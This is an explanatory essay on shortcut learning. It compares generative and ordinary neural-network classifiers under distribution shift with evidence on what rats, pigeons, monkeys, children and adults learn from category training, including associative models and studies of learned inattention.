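Li and colleagues recommend using a generative classifier. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input, whereas a generative classifier learns the probability of the input given each label and chooses the label that best explains the input. It has to account for the whole input, so learning a shortcut isn't enough. In a photograph of a cow on grass, for example, it has to predict the cow as well as the grass.

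The classifier then combines what it has learned about shape and background. Suppose that shape points to the right animal 99% of the time and the background 95% of the time, independently within each category. For a cow on sand, shape gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "cow", and the background gives odds of 19 to 1 against. The combined odds are about 5 to 1 in favour, so the classifier is right. An ideal ordinary classifier would reach the same odds, but gradient starvation may prevent a real network from learning enough about shape.

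For images, Li and colleagues trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, they added noise to it and chose the label with which the model removed the noise most accurately. For text, they trained a language model on passages that each began with their category. To classify a new passage, they chose the category that made its words most probable.

The table compares these classifiers with ordinary ones. The shifted score is worst-group accuracy, except for the tissue slides, where it is accuracy at a new hospital.

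| Task | Ordinary, i.i.d. test | Generative, i.i.d. test | Ordinary, shifted | Best of the four other methods, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| Blond or not blond (celebrity photographs) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Land use in satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
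| Toxic online comments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The "four other methods" are ordinary training and the three methods for reducing shortcuts. All the classifiers were trained from scratch, without pre-training on ImageNet, which is why the Waterbirds score for ordinary training is far below the scores of the pre-trained networks described earlier. The generative classifier's score of 79.4% is also below the 91% to 93% that pre-trained networks have reached with group labels.

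The image models had some help from other data, because they worked on images compressed by a pre-trained network. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still nearly twice the ordinary score. Accuracy on tissue slides from the new hospital rose to 93.8%.

Size doesn't seem to explain the advantage. The diffusion models were about 15 times as large as a ResNet-50, but larger ordinary networks did not close the gap. For the online comments, the researchers compared three ways of training the same language model. Training it to predict the comment and then the label gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, no better than training it to predict the label alone (35.7%). Training it to predict the comment from the label gave 61.4%. Modelling the whole input therefore helped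 only when the model had to learn how the input depends on the category.

Training on more categories helped less than using a generative classifier in this comparison. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 that had learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories on the celebrity photographs. This improved its performance, but at the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, the generative classifier still did better on the worst group.

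### When generative classifiers lose

However, accuracy on ordinary test data fell by nearly 11 points for the online comments and slightly for the celebrity photographs. The diffusion method is also slow at classification because it tries 100 samples of noise with each category. Li and colleagues say it currently requires an impractical amount of computation.

The researchers used simple artificial data to find out when the generative approach fails. The core feature averaged +1 in one category and −1 in the other, a shortcut was right 90% of the time, and 1,024 further features were noise. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the core feature almost always identified the category. A simple generative method, which fits a bell curve to each category, gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression, the corresponding ordinary method, needed thousands.

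When Li and colleagues raised the core feature's standard deviation within each category to 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. A rule that used the core feature alone would still have been right about 95% of the time, more often than the shortcut. So the generative method can do worse when the core feature varies too much, even if that feature is the better guide. It also did worse when the noise features were weak, because logistic regression then had less opportunity to overfit. These results are for linear methods, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same properties are hard to measure in real images or text.

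Purely generative training may not be the best choice for recognising shape either. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design with different mixtures of generative and discriminative objectives. On cue-conflict images, the networks with the most human-like shape preference were those trained with intermediate mixtures. Chang Ortega and colleagues also cite evidence that blurring an ordinary classifier's input images can reproduce part of the shape preference that other researchers had attributed to generative training.

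## What animals learn from category training

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed if the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners who knew the answer moved very slightly when Hans reached the right number, and he had learned to stop tapping when they did, though nobody had meant to train him to do this.

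An animal that learns to sort pictures may be using an easier cue than the one the experimenter has in mind. Testing it with new pictures won't reveal this if they contain the same cue, just as asking Clever Hans new sums would not have shown his owner that the horse was responding to the questioner's body language.

### Animals that used an easier cue

In *Do rats use shape to solve “shape discriminations”?* (Minini and Jeffery, 2006), rats learned to tell triangles from squares by relying on differences in brightness in the lower part of the display, not on shape. In a review of such experiments, *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats*, Zoccolan (2015) mentions that the triangle pointed downwards, which suggests why this worked. A downward-pointing triangle has a quarter of its area in the lower half of its height, whereas a square has half. A rat could therefore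 compare how much white there was near the bottom and ignore the corners and sides.

Minini and Jeffery prevented this strategy in a second experiment by using squares and rectangles of varying size. Zoccolan reports that they concluded rats choosing between two figures don't spontaneously use shape if a simpler visual cue is available.

In the 1930s, Karl Lashley trained rats to jump from a platform at one of two cards 20 cm away. The correct card fell back and let the rat through to food, while the wrong one stayed put and the rat dropped into a net. The rats learned to tell a triangle from a circle or a cross, and they still chose correctly when the figures changed size or appeared only as outlines. But when Lashley covered parts of the figures, he found most rats were reacting to only one part, usually the lower or inner edge. A rat can therefore recognise a figure at a new size without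 using its whole shape.

D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained seven capuchin monkeys to respond differently to slides with and without people. After 20 to 100 training examples, the monkeys could sort new slides better than chance the first time they saw them. Three also did well on a different collection of slides.

Later literature attributes their choices largely to a single feature, the colour red. The new slides were much like an i.i.d. test, so they could not have exposed a reliance on red. The second collection could have exposed it only if red no longer predicted which slides showed people.

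### Animals that used more than one cue

Whether rats use a simple cue can depend on what they are trained to distinguish. Isadore Krechevsky trained rats to choose between two arrays with the same number of small squares, one grouped into rows and the other into columns. He then gave rats trained to choose rows a choice between the rows and a new pattern, continuous horizontal stripes. They usually chose the stripes, although only the rows had ever earned them food, so they had apparently learned something about horizontal patterns in general.

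Rats trained to tell rows or columns from an X made of fewer squares showed no such preference for stripes. Zoccolan points out that the rats could have solved this task by comparing overall brightness. Both tasks had two categories, so the difference in what the rats learned came from the choice of the second category.

Zoccolan lists other evidence that rats can process shape. For example, they can tell apart patterns matched for simple visual properties, and can use either position or shape, depending on the task. He concludes that rats can recognise objects by combining several features of their shape.

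In a more recent experiment comparing rats with people, researchers trained rats on a pair of objects that differed in concavity and in the alignment of their parts. The rats scored 86% on the original pair, 79% on a pair that differed only in concavity and 68% on a pair that differed only in alignment, so they had learned to use both. Brightness also influenced them, since they tended to do worse when the wrong object was not much brighter than the right one. But after small changes to the objects, including their size, the rats still scored at least 69% on every pair, even when the difference in brightness disappeared or reversed.

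The researchers next used an image-recognition network to choose pairs that would require different strategies. The network's early layers, which detect simple patterns, could separate some pairs better than its later layers could, while the later layers were better at separating others. Rats scored 65% on the pairs that suited the early layers and 56% on those that suited the later ones. People did better on the pairs that suited the later layers.

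Across all the tests with new images, rats and people mostly found different pairs difficult. The correlation between their scores was 0.18, although the data were reliable enough to allow about 0.60. Two species can therefore learn the same binary task and both do better than chance on new images while relying on different features. The features the rats used remain mostly unknown, because the network's layers together explained only 10% of the variation in the rats' scores.

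*Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014), a review of research on pigeons, describes an experiment by Aust and Huber that included a test much like the photograph of a cow on sand. Some pigeons earned food by pecking at pictures with people, and others by pecking at pictures without people. Aust and Huber then put people on backgrounds that had gone with the opposite outcome. The pigeons that had earned food for pictures with people continued to respond to the people, while those that had earned food for pictures without people showed no consistent preference.

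An earlier experiment by Edwards and Honig used photographs of the same scenes with and without people, so the background was useless as a cue. Pigeons learned quickly when the pictures with people earned food, but when the pictures without people did, they learned as slowly as pigeons that had to memorise an arbitrary grouping. The categories were the same in both cases, so what a pigeon learns from a binary task can depend on which category the trainer rewards.

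Binary training can also produce rules that work on unfamiliar kinds of object. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported training three monkeys on more than ten binary tasks, such as telling animate from inanimate things, over about 315,000 trials. Wang's commentary on this work, *Visual Categorization*, uses a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other to illustrate how several rules can fit the same examples. The learner could be separating birds from fish or flying animals from swimming ones, and how it classified a penguin would show which.

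The monkeys learned common categories in two or three days and applied them to new images, including images of kinds of object they hadn't seen in training. Control tests showed that they weren't memorising pictures or relying on a single cue such as colour or fur texture. When the researchers assigned images to two groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly.

The monkeys also failed to generalise a distinction between Eastern and Western cultural objects, which people did well. Wang suggests that this distinction may require cultural knowledge as well as vision. Wang leaves open whether the monkeys understood what it means to be alive or had only learned visual patterns associated with living things. Ruling out each cue individually does not settle this, because the monkeys could have combined several.

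### Cues that compete

Associative theories describe learning as the strengthening of links between cues and outcomes. In the Rescorla–Wagner model, the best-known of these theories, all the cues present on a trial share one prediction error, which is the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it expects. The strength V of each cue changes by

ΔV = α(λ − total V),

where α is how quickly the animal learns about that cue, λ is the strength that the reward can support, and total V is the combined strength of all the cues present.

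Suppose a rat always finds food behind a figure that is both bright at the bottom and square. Let λ be 1, and let α be 0.4 for brightness and 0.1 for shape, because brightness is easier to notice.

| Trial | Error before learning | Strength of brightness | Strength of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

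Shape and brightness predict food equally well. Trained alone, shape would eventually have reached a strength of 1. It stops at 0.20 because the two cues together already predict the food, which leaves no error to learn from. Psychologists call this overshadowing.

If the rat has learned about brightness first, it learns even less about shape. With brightness already at 0.90, only 0.10 of the error remains, and shape gains a fifth of that, or 0.02. This effect, called blocking, resembles gradient starvation in neural networks, where a feature learned early reduces the learning signal for others.

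If brightness is sometimes wrong, the rat eventually learns to rely on shape instead. In this example, shape is always right and brightness is right on 95% of trials. Food counts as +1 and no food as −1, and each cue has a value of +1 or −1 depending on which outcome it indicates. With the same learning rates, the average strengths after 10 trials are about 0.65 for brightness and 0.30 for shape, so the rat follows brightness when the two disagree. Shape overtakes brightness after about 30 trials, and the strength of brightness falls towards zero with further training.

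The theory therefore predicts that animals will keep using the shortcut if the easy cue always indicates the right category, but will use it only temporarily if the cue has exceptions. Real animals may need far more trials to move past the shortcut than these invented learning rates imply, so an experimenter who stops training early could see only the shortcut.

Miller and Shettleworth (2007) used a model of this type, in which cues compete, to explain how animals use the shape of an enclosure and the features inside it to find a hidden reward. The animal's choices affect how often it sees each cue paired with reward, so learning about one cue can appear to block learning about another, leave it unaffected or even help it, depending on the enclosure and the features.

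### More pictures in each category

Soto and Wasserman explain category learning in pigeons with their common elements model, which combines this kind of competition with many visual features. In the model, each picture has some features that it shares with other members of its category and some that are unique to it. All of these features can become linked to a response, and they share the same prediction error.

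A simplified version shows why the number of training pictures should matter. Suppose every picture in a category has one shared feature and one unique feature, the animal learns about both equally quickly, and it sees each of N pictures equally often. Each trial strengthens the shared feature, while a unique feature gains strength only when its own picture appears. The shared feature therefore becomes about N times as strong as each unique one. Since the strengths of a picture's two features must add up to 1 by the end of training, the shared feature's strength is then N/(N + 1).

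A new picture from the category has the shared feature but none of the features unique to the training pictures, so the animal responds to it as strongly as it responds to the shared feature alone. The strength of that response is 0.50 after training on one picture, 0.80 after four and 0.92 after twelve.

The calculation also predicts slower learning with more pictures. If the learning rate is 0.1 for each feature, the response to a single repeated picture reaches 0.7 after 6 trials, because both of its features gain strength on every trial. If the animal never sees the same picture twice, only the shared feature helps, and the response takes 12 trials to reach 0.7.

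Soto and Wasserman report that pigeons took longer to reach 70% correct when each category had more training pictures, but then did better on new pictures. The pigeons could even learn categories from pictures that never repeated, though more slowly. Their full model reproduces the effects of category size on learning speed and transfer to new pictures.

Monkeys may learn at a different speed from pigeons. Altschul, Jensen and Terrace (2017), in *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques*, describe an earlier study in which monkeys sorted 2,248 pictures by whether they contained people. Learning was faster and final accuracy was higher than in previous work that used far fewer pictures, though other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

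Animals seem to need many examples of some discriminations before they generalise at all. Baboons learning to recognise upright pictures applied the rule to new pictures only after seeing more than 350. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) reports that pigeons could judge whether two new pictures were the same or different after training on 152 pairs a day, drawn from 232 pictures, but not after training on a much smaller set.

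Better transfer is not evidence that the animal has learned the intended concept, because in the simplified calculation the shared feature reaches a strength of N/(N + 1) whether it is a human face or a patch of red.

A shared feature can even lead pigeons to use a category when they would do better to ignore it. In one experiment, Wasserman and colleagues used two categories of pictures and four response keys, and divided each category's pictures between its own two keys. A pigeon that knew only a picture's category could narrow its choice to two keys and score 50%. To score higher, it had to learn the individual pictures. The pigeons learned the categories first, although the task did not require them to sort by category, and learned the individual pictures only later. Shared features gain strength faster because they occur on more trials.

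### Training on four or sixteen categories

Jensen and Altschul argue that a tailor-made classifier is harder to find when there are more categories. If they are right, animals trained on several categories at once should be less likely to use shortcuts.

In 1988, Bhatt and colleagues trained pigeons on photographs of cats, flowers, cars and chairs. Each category had its own response key, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Pusch and colleagues report that the pigeons learned all four categories at once, and learned the natural and artificial ones equally quickly.

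In a later experiment, published in 2015, Wasserman and colleagues trained pigeons on 16 categories. They began with eight pictures of each, 128 in total, and later added four more per category. According to Altschul and colleagues, the pigeons had to distinguish only two categories on each trial, so guessing was right half the time. They also point out that there were few enough pictures for the birds to have memorised them.

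Altschul and colleagues made both the test and the picture set harder. They showed monkeys four pictures at once on a touchscreen, one from each of four categories, and the monkeys had to touch them in a fixed category order. One monkey, for example, had to touch the bird first, then the flower, the cat and the person. The first wrong touch ended the trial. The pictures and their positions changed from trial to trial. Touching the pictures in random order would earn a reward on about 4% of trials.

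Three rhesus macaques learned the task with photographs of birds, cats, flowers and people. The researchers deliberately varied the thousands of photographs in each category. The pictures of people, for example, showed groups and individuals, both near and far, and some people from behind. Four other macaques learned it with paintings by Dalí, Gérôme, Monet and Van Gogh. They saw only 1% to 2% of a painting at a time, too little to make its subject clear.

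Training had 15 stages. At first, three of the four pictures stayed the same throughout a session, and the researchers gradually increased the number that changed. Once a monkey had mastered the version in which all four changed, the researchers recorded 25 more sessions of 40 trials.

With photographs, the monkeys' first touch was correct at least 75% of the time (25% by chance). When it was correct, their second was correct at least 83% of the time (33% by chance), and their third at least 85% (50% by chance). The monkeys earned a reward on about half the trials with photographs and about a third with paintings. People who tried the task also found the paintings harder.

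### Could simple association explain it?

Altschul and colleagues argue that no current form of association theory can explain these results. Such a theory needs features that can become linked to reward, and they say the pieces of painting had no consistent, discrete features of this kind. The monkeys must therefore have judged the overall appearance of each piece.

To support this, the researchers gave the same pictures to two computer classifiers. One was a bag-of-features classifier, the type Jensen and Altschul had used in their simulation. The monkeys were better than this classifier at the first choice, which was the hardest. The other was AlexNet, which had already been trained to recognise photographs. The researchers fitted a separate classifier to the activity in one AlexNet layer at a time, to sort the pictures into the four categories. The table gives the share of trials on which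 all four pictures would have been in the right order.

| Learner | Photographs | Paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Random touching | 4% | 4% |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 3% | 1% |
| AlexNet, layer 2 | 34% | 16% |
| AlexNet, layer 3 | 54% | 33% |
| AlexNet, layer 7 | 84% | 35% |
| Monkeys | about half | about a third |

AlexNet as a whole did better than the monkeys. Altschul and colleagues regard it as a cognitive model rather than an associative one, because a network of that size builds representations of the images it processes.

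But their results could still have an associative explanation. AlexNet's third layer alone gave almost the same scores as the monkeys on both kinds of picture, and a relatively simple classifier could assign categories from its activity. An animal with visual features of similar complexity might score as well by linking many of them to the correct response. The similar scores show that association may be enough for the task when the features are good enough, though they don't prove that monkeys work this way. AlexNet had also learned its features from a great many labelled photographs.

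The common elements model extracts increasingly complex visual features in several stages, then links them to responses by error-driven learning. Pusch and colleagues report that it captures most of what pigeons do in categorisation tasks. Many features control pigeons' choices at the same time, and Soto and Wasserman note that adding up their separate effects often predicts the choices well. The argument for training on more categories depends on the premise that a learner can't easily combine many features, and this finding weakens that premise.

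The monkey experiment is therefore good evidence that the animals did not rely on just one or two obvious cues, especially for the paintings. It is weaker evidence against association in general, since the bag-of-features classifier may have performed poorly only because it had the wrong features.

The monkeys could also have used a separate shortcut for each category of photograph. Altschul and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier pigeon experiment, where an "eye detector" would have been enough to pick out most of the cats. In their own task, a monkey with a cue for each of three categories could identify the fourth picture by elimination. Altschul and colleagues didn't remove eyes, petals or any other suspected cue from the photographs. The pieces of painting had no recognisable subjects, but a painter's usual colours or brushwork could still have identified the category.

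The experiment also cannot show that training on four categories made the monkeys rely less on shortcuts than training on two would have, because all seven learned four categories. The experiments by Bhatt and by Wasserman and their colleagues, with 4 and 16 categories, also had no comparison group that learned fewer. Zhang and colleagues did test for simple cues, but each of their tasks had only two categories.

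Lazareva and colleagues came closer to a comparison by teaching pigeons to sort the same photographs in two ways. The birds chose between cars, chairs, flowers and people when they had four keys, and between natural and artificial objects when they had two. They learned the two-way task faster when the categories that shared a key looked similar, and the four-way task faster when those categories looked different. But each bird learned both tasks during the same period, so the results can't show whether birds trained only on the two-way task would have relied on simpler features.

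## What people learn from category training

Someone who sorts pictures into categories correctly may not have learned what the members of each category are like. Researchers can check by asking the person to rate how typical a picture is or to guess a missing feature.

A diagnostic feature distinguishes one category from another, while a characteristic feature is common among a category's members. Flying is characteristic of birds, but it doesn't distinguish them from bats. When two categories are equally common, seeing a feature that 80% of each have leaves the odds between them at 1 to 1. If 80% of one category and 20% of the other have the feature, seeing it changes the odds to 4 to 1 in favor of the first.

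### Typical features that people ignored

Chin-Parker and Ross (2002), in *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference*, tested whether people learn characteristic features that aren't diagnostic. They drew imaginary bugs with five attributes, such as legs, tail and eyes, and gave each attribute two versions, written here as 1 and 0.

| Category | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
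| Deeger | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| Lokad | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Koozle | 1 1 0 0 0 |

Each training bug differed from its category's typical pattern in one attribute, so each typical feature appeared in 80% of the category's bugs. In the first experiment, everyone learned Deegers and one other category. For people who learned Deegers and Lokads, the first three attributes distinguished the categories, and the last two had the same typical features in both. For people who learned Deegers and Koozles, only the last three attributes distinguished the categories.

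Half the participants learned by classification. They saw a bug, chose a category and found out whether they were right. The other half learned by inference. They saw a labelled bug with one attribute missing and chose the version of that attribute that belonged there. Training continued until a participant got nine out of ten right. A rule based on one diagnostic attribute gets only eight out of ten right, so the people who learned by classification must have combined attributes or memorised exceptions.

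Of the 50 students in this experiment, the 40 who reached the standard then saw pairs of Deegers and chose the more typical one in each. In some pairs, both bugs had four typical features, but one had all three diagnostic features and the other had only two. Classification learners chose the bug with more diagnostic features 79% of the time, and inference learners 56%, which was not reliably different from guessing. Eight of the ten students who did not reach the standard were inference learners, so the two groups may have differed in ability by the time of the test.

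A second experiment, with 48 people in the final analysis, used ratings of typicality from 1 to 7:

| Typical diagnostic features | Typical features shared by both categories | Rating after classification | Rating after inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.92 | 6.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.98 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.88 | 4.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.39 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.93 | 3.66 |

For classification learners, losing a diagnostic feature lowered the rating by about 1.5 points, while losing a shared feature made almost no difference. Inference learners' ratings fell by 1.1 to 1.3 points for each diagnostic feature lost and by 0.6 to 0.9 for each shared one. Chin-Parker and Ross revisited the comparison in a journal article, *Diagnosticity and prototypicality in category learning* (2004).

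The classification learners had become something like Jensen and Altschul's tailor-made classifiers, though they used more than one feature. Suppose someone tells Deegers from Lokads by whether most of the first three attributes have the Deeger version. That rule sorts all the training bugs correctly, but it calls a typical Koozle a Deeger. Training on all three categories might prevent this mistake, because each of the five attributes would then separate at least one pair of categories. However, nobody in these experiments learned more than two categories, and adding a category that differed from Deegers only in the first three attributes would not have made the other two attributes useful.

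### Inferring a missing feature

The psychologists Yamauchi and Markman pointed out in 1998 that classification and inference are formally equivalent if the category label counts as another feature. In both tasks, the learner predicts a missing feature from the rest. The missing feature is the label in classification and a different feature in inference.

The tasks still require different knowledge. A person learning to tell birds from bats can ignore flying because both fly, but a person who has to say how a bird gets from one tree to another needs to know that birds fly.

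The order of the tasks can also matter. As Chin-Parker and Ross report, Yamauchi and Markman found that inference training helped people who then learned by classification, but classification training did not help people who then learned by inference. Chin-Parker and Ross also cite experiments in which inference learners noticed which features went together within a category, while classification learners did not.

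*Cognition of relational discovery* describes experiments by Goldwater and colleagues in which inference training helped people discover relations among features and apply them to quite different problems. But these people did worse than people trained by classification, both during training and on problems similar to the training ones.

Morgan and Johansen (2020) note in *Comparing methods of category learning* that inference learners typically see the category label as part of each example, whereas classification learners do not. They propose that the label itself could encourage people to look for rules. Some of the difference between the groups might therefore come from seeing the label rather than from the question people answer.

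### Watching or guessing

A third way to learn is to look at labelled examples without guessing their categories. In *Observation versus classification in supervised category learning* (2015), Levering and Kurtz compared this with classification and found that observers became more sensitive to how features were distributed within a category and to correlations between features. Observation resembles the training of a generative classifier, which also learns what the members of each category are like.

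*Strategy Development and Feedback Processing During Complex Category Learning* (Tilton-Bolowsky, Vallila-Rohter and Arbel, 2021) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the study, 38 young adults learned to sort cartoon animals that varied in ten features, such as leg length and nose shape. The typical animals of the two categories were opposites in all ten. Each person learned one set of animals by observation and another by guessing and receiving feedback. More people based their answers on several features after learning with feedback than after learning by observation.

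The two results are compatible because all ten features in the animal task were diagnostic. Using more of them made a person better at telling the categories apart, so the study measured how many diagnostic features people combined. It could not show whether they would also have learned a feature that both categories shared. The classification learners in Chin-Parker and Ross's study also used several diagnostic features, but they ignored the shared ones.

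People differ in how many features they use, even within one task. In a well-known experiment, people predict rain or sunshine from combinations of cards showing geometric shapes. Tilton-Bolowsky and colleagues describe earlier research that found three strategies in this task. Some people combined several cards, some relied on a single card, and others learned only from the trials that showed one card and guessed on the rest. A binary task therefore allows people to rely on a single cue but doesn't force them to.

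Tilton-Bolowsky and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. About a quarter of a second after feedback, the recordings showed a negative wave that many researchers interpret as a response to prediction errors. This wave weakened during training in people who relied on a single feature. They may have made smaller prediction errors as they learned, or they may have stopped paying attention to feedback, and it isn't possible to tell which from the recordings.

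Researchers still disagree about which kind of training teaches categories best. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* cites many studies in which classification worked better than observation. Guessing the category makes people retrieve what they have learned, which can strengthen memory, and it draws attention to the features they will need to classify items later. But guessing is more demanding, since the learner has to consider possible rules for every category.

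### Learning what to ignore

In *Eyetracking and Selective Attention in Category Learning*, Rehder and Hoffman tracked people's eye movements during category training and found that they learned to look at the features they needed for classification. A later experiment, *The Effect of Feedback on Attention Allocation in Category Learning*, partly replicated this. By the end of training, people spent less time looking at the least diagnostic feature, but the likelihood that they looked at it at all had not fallen significantly.

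Ignoring a useless feature is efficient until the task changes. In *The costs of supervised classification* (2010), Hoffman and Rehder tested what happens when people need a feature they have learned to ignore. *Predicting Learned Inattention from Attentional Selectivity and Optimization* (2019) describes the experiment.

The examples varied in three dimensions. In the first phase, only one dimension distinguished two categories. In the second phase, people learned two new categories that differed only in another dimension, and in the third phase the remaining dimension distinguished the categories. Some people learned by classifying examples throughout, and others by inferring missing features. The inference learners had a reason to keep looking at all three dimensions, since any of them could be missing.

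When the useful dimension changed, classification learners had more difficulty than inference learners with the new categories. Their first task had also reduced their attention to the newly useful dimension: they were much less likely to look at it than they had been at the start of the experiment, before any training.

The 2019 study tested for the same effect, called learned inattention, in 38 adults who sorted cartoon creatures into "Flurps" and "Jalets". One feature, such as the tail, always indicated the right category, and five others indicated it 80% of the time. A seventh feature, such as a button on the neck, looked the same on every creature.

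After 30 training trials, people took a cue-conflict test, in which each creature's tail indicated one category and its imperfect features came from the other. They followed the tail in 88.4% of their answers. The tail and the button then swapped roles without warning, so that the tail looked the same on every creature and the button always indicated the category. After another 30 training trials, people followed the button in only 36.6% of their answers to conflict items.

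The eye-tracking results help explain this. During the first phase, the share of time people spent looking at the button fell from 3.6% to 1.5%. In the second phase, they looked much more at the imperfect features, but they did not look more at the button as training continued, even though the button was the best guide available.

The researchers measured how selectively people looked by the entropy of their gaze, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of time spent on each feature. Divided by its maximum, this ranges from 0 for a person who looks at only one feature to 1 for a person who looks at all seven equally. Learned inattention depended on how selective people were overall and on how much more selective they became during the first phase.

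The fall from 88.4% to 36.6% probably exaggerates the harm from earlier learning. Instructions and feedback in the first phase told people about the perfect feature, while feedback in the second phase gave only the correct category. The experiment had no group that started with the second task, so it can't separate the effects of earlier learning and poorer feedback. People could also do fairly well without the button. Their accuracy on the training creatures fell only from 93.9% to 81.3%, and anyone who used just one of the imperfect features would have scored 80%.

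People may keep using an imperfect rule even when someone shows them a better one. In *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000) first let people learn to rely on a fairly accurate predictor. At various points in training, a diagram then showed them how a complex relationship between two other predictors could give perfect performance. The researchers describe the outcome as resistance to restructuring knowledge. The networks of Shah and colleagues similarly kept using a simple but imperfect feature. The people had an additional reason to persist, because their rule had already given them many correct answers.

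In two eye-tracking experiments, *Extremely Selective Attention* (2009) found that people can quickly learn to look at different features for members of different categories. Training on more categories may therefore not prevent shortcuts, because a person could use a separate giveaway for each category, as a network can. Hoffman and Murphy (2006), in *Category dimensionality and feature knowledge*, compared categories with four and eight dimensions and found that people learned more features as easily as fewer.

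### More than two categories

In *Category Number Impacts Rule-Based but Not Information-Integration Category Learning* (2004), Maddox and colleagues varied the number of categories in two kinds of task. In a rule-based task, people can put the solution into words, such as "long lines belong to A". In an information-integration task, they have to combine dimensions in a way that is hard to describe, such as weighing a line's length against its angle.

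In the rule-based task, going from two categories to four changed accuracy and the strategies people seemed to use. In the integration task, it had no effect on accuracy and little effect on strategy. The researchers inferred strategies by fitting mathematical models to people's answers, which comes closer than an accuracy score to measuring which features people used. The experiment shows that the number of categories can change how people learn. But it did not include a shortcut that later stopped working, so it does not show that more categories make people learn the intended concept.

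The number of categories may also matter less than which ones a learner has to tell apart. In *The role of contrast in category learning*, Altenhof and Lupyan (2025) taught 223 students four categories of unfamiliar shapes. The categories formed a circle, so each had two neighbours that were meant to be equally similar to it. On every training trial, students saw a category name and two shapes, and chose the shape that went with the name. Some students always compared A with B and C with D, while others always compared A with D and B with C. All of them learned four categories, but they only had to distinguish each category from one other during training.

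Later, the students had to choose among all four names for each shape. They had compared the correct category with one of its neighbours in training but not the other, and when they made mistakes, they more often picked the neighbour they had not compared. They were also less accurate at choosing between two shapes when the shapes came from neighbouring categories they had not compared. The benefit of having compared two categories was smaller for less typical shapes, which had not appeared in training.

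The shapes were less evenly spaced than intended. When students judged which neighbouring category looked more similar to a shape, their answers depended strongly on where the categories lay on the circle, though overall they chose the two neighbours about equally often. The uneven spacing matters less for the naming errors because the researchers used both sets of pairings, so a pair of shapes that looked unusually similar was a trained comparison for some students and an untrained one for others.

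This suggests a limit on what extra categories can do. Someone who learns to tell cows from camels and sheep from goats has seen four categories, but doesn't have to tell cows from sheep during training.

More answer choices on each trial may not help either. Kattner, Cox and Green (2016), in *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, taught people four new categories in one of four ways. Altenhof and Lupyan report that people transferred best to a new discrimination after training in which they answered yes or no to whether an example matched a given name. People who chose among three names did worse, as did those given two other kinds of training that grouped or mixed the categories. All the groups learned the same number of categories, so the difference came from the task.

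Altschul and colleagues also gave 41 students the task in which monkeys touched four pictures in a fixed category order. Unlike the monkeys, the students had no earlier training. The researchers told them only to click on the images and try to get as many correct responses as possible. The students completed 120 trials with the photographs, then 200 with the pieces of paintings.

Most students were almost perfect on the photographs within 40 trials, though a few never did better than chance. They already knew the four categories and had names for them, so they mainly had to work out the order. The paintings were much harder. After 200 trials, students were right about 70% of the time on each of the first three choices, much like the monkeys, and some had hardly improved. At 70% per choice, a person completes about 34% of trials, since the last choice is automatic.

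With photographs, students eventually paused before the first click and then made the other three quickly, as though they had planned the whole sequence, but they kept pausing before later choices with paintings. Altschul and colleagues conclude that people without names for the categories fall back on a way of classifying that they share with other primates. This is plausible, but every student saw the photographs first, and the pieces of painting differed from the photographs in many ways besides whether people could name them. As with the monkeys, no comparison group learned only two categories.

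### Varied examples and a preference for shape

*How variability shapes learning and generalization* (Raviv, Lupyan and Green, 2022) reviews research on varied training examples and concludes that more variable training usually makes learning harder at first but improves performance on new examples. Soto and Wasserman reported a matching result for pigeons trained on larger sets of pictures.

In *Learn locally, think globally* (2010), Perry and colleagues taught 12 categories of object to sixteen 18-month-old children, varying the examples but not the number of categories. Half of the children saw examples that were very similar to each other, and the other half saw examples that differed widely. Both groups learned the names of the objects they had seen, so a test on those objects would not have revealed a difference between the groups.

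Only the children given varied examples applied the names to new members of the categories. They also generalized beyond the 12 categories, extending names for unfamiliar solid objects to objects of the same shape, and names for substances that don't hold a shape to things of the same material. Their vocabulary also grew faster outside the laboratory. Each group had only eight children, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

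*Object name learning provides on-the-job training for attention* (Smith et al., 2002) showed that training can teach toddlers to attend to shape. Over nine weeks, 17-month-olds played with objects from several unfamiliar categories and heard their names. Objects with the same name had the same shape. The children came to expect objects that shared a new name to have the same shape too, and they learned many more object names at home during the study.

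In a second experiment, the effect required both names and consistently organised categories. Hearing many names was not enough if the objects that shared a name had no property in common. Feinman and Lake's networks likewise developed a bias towards whichever feature the labels consistently matched.
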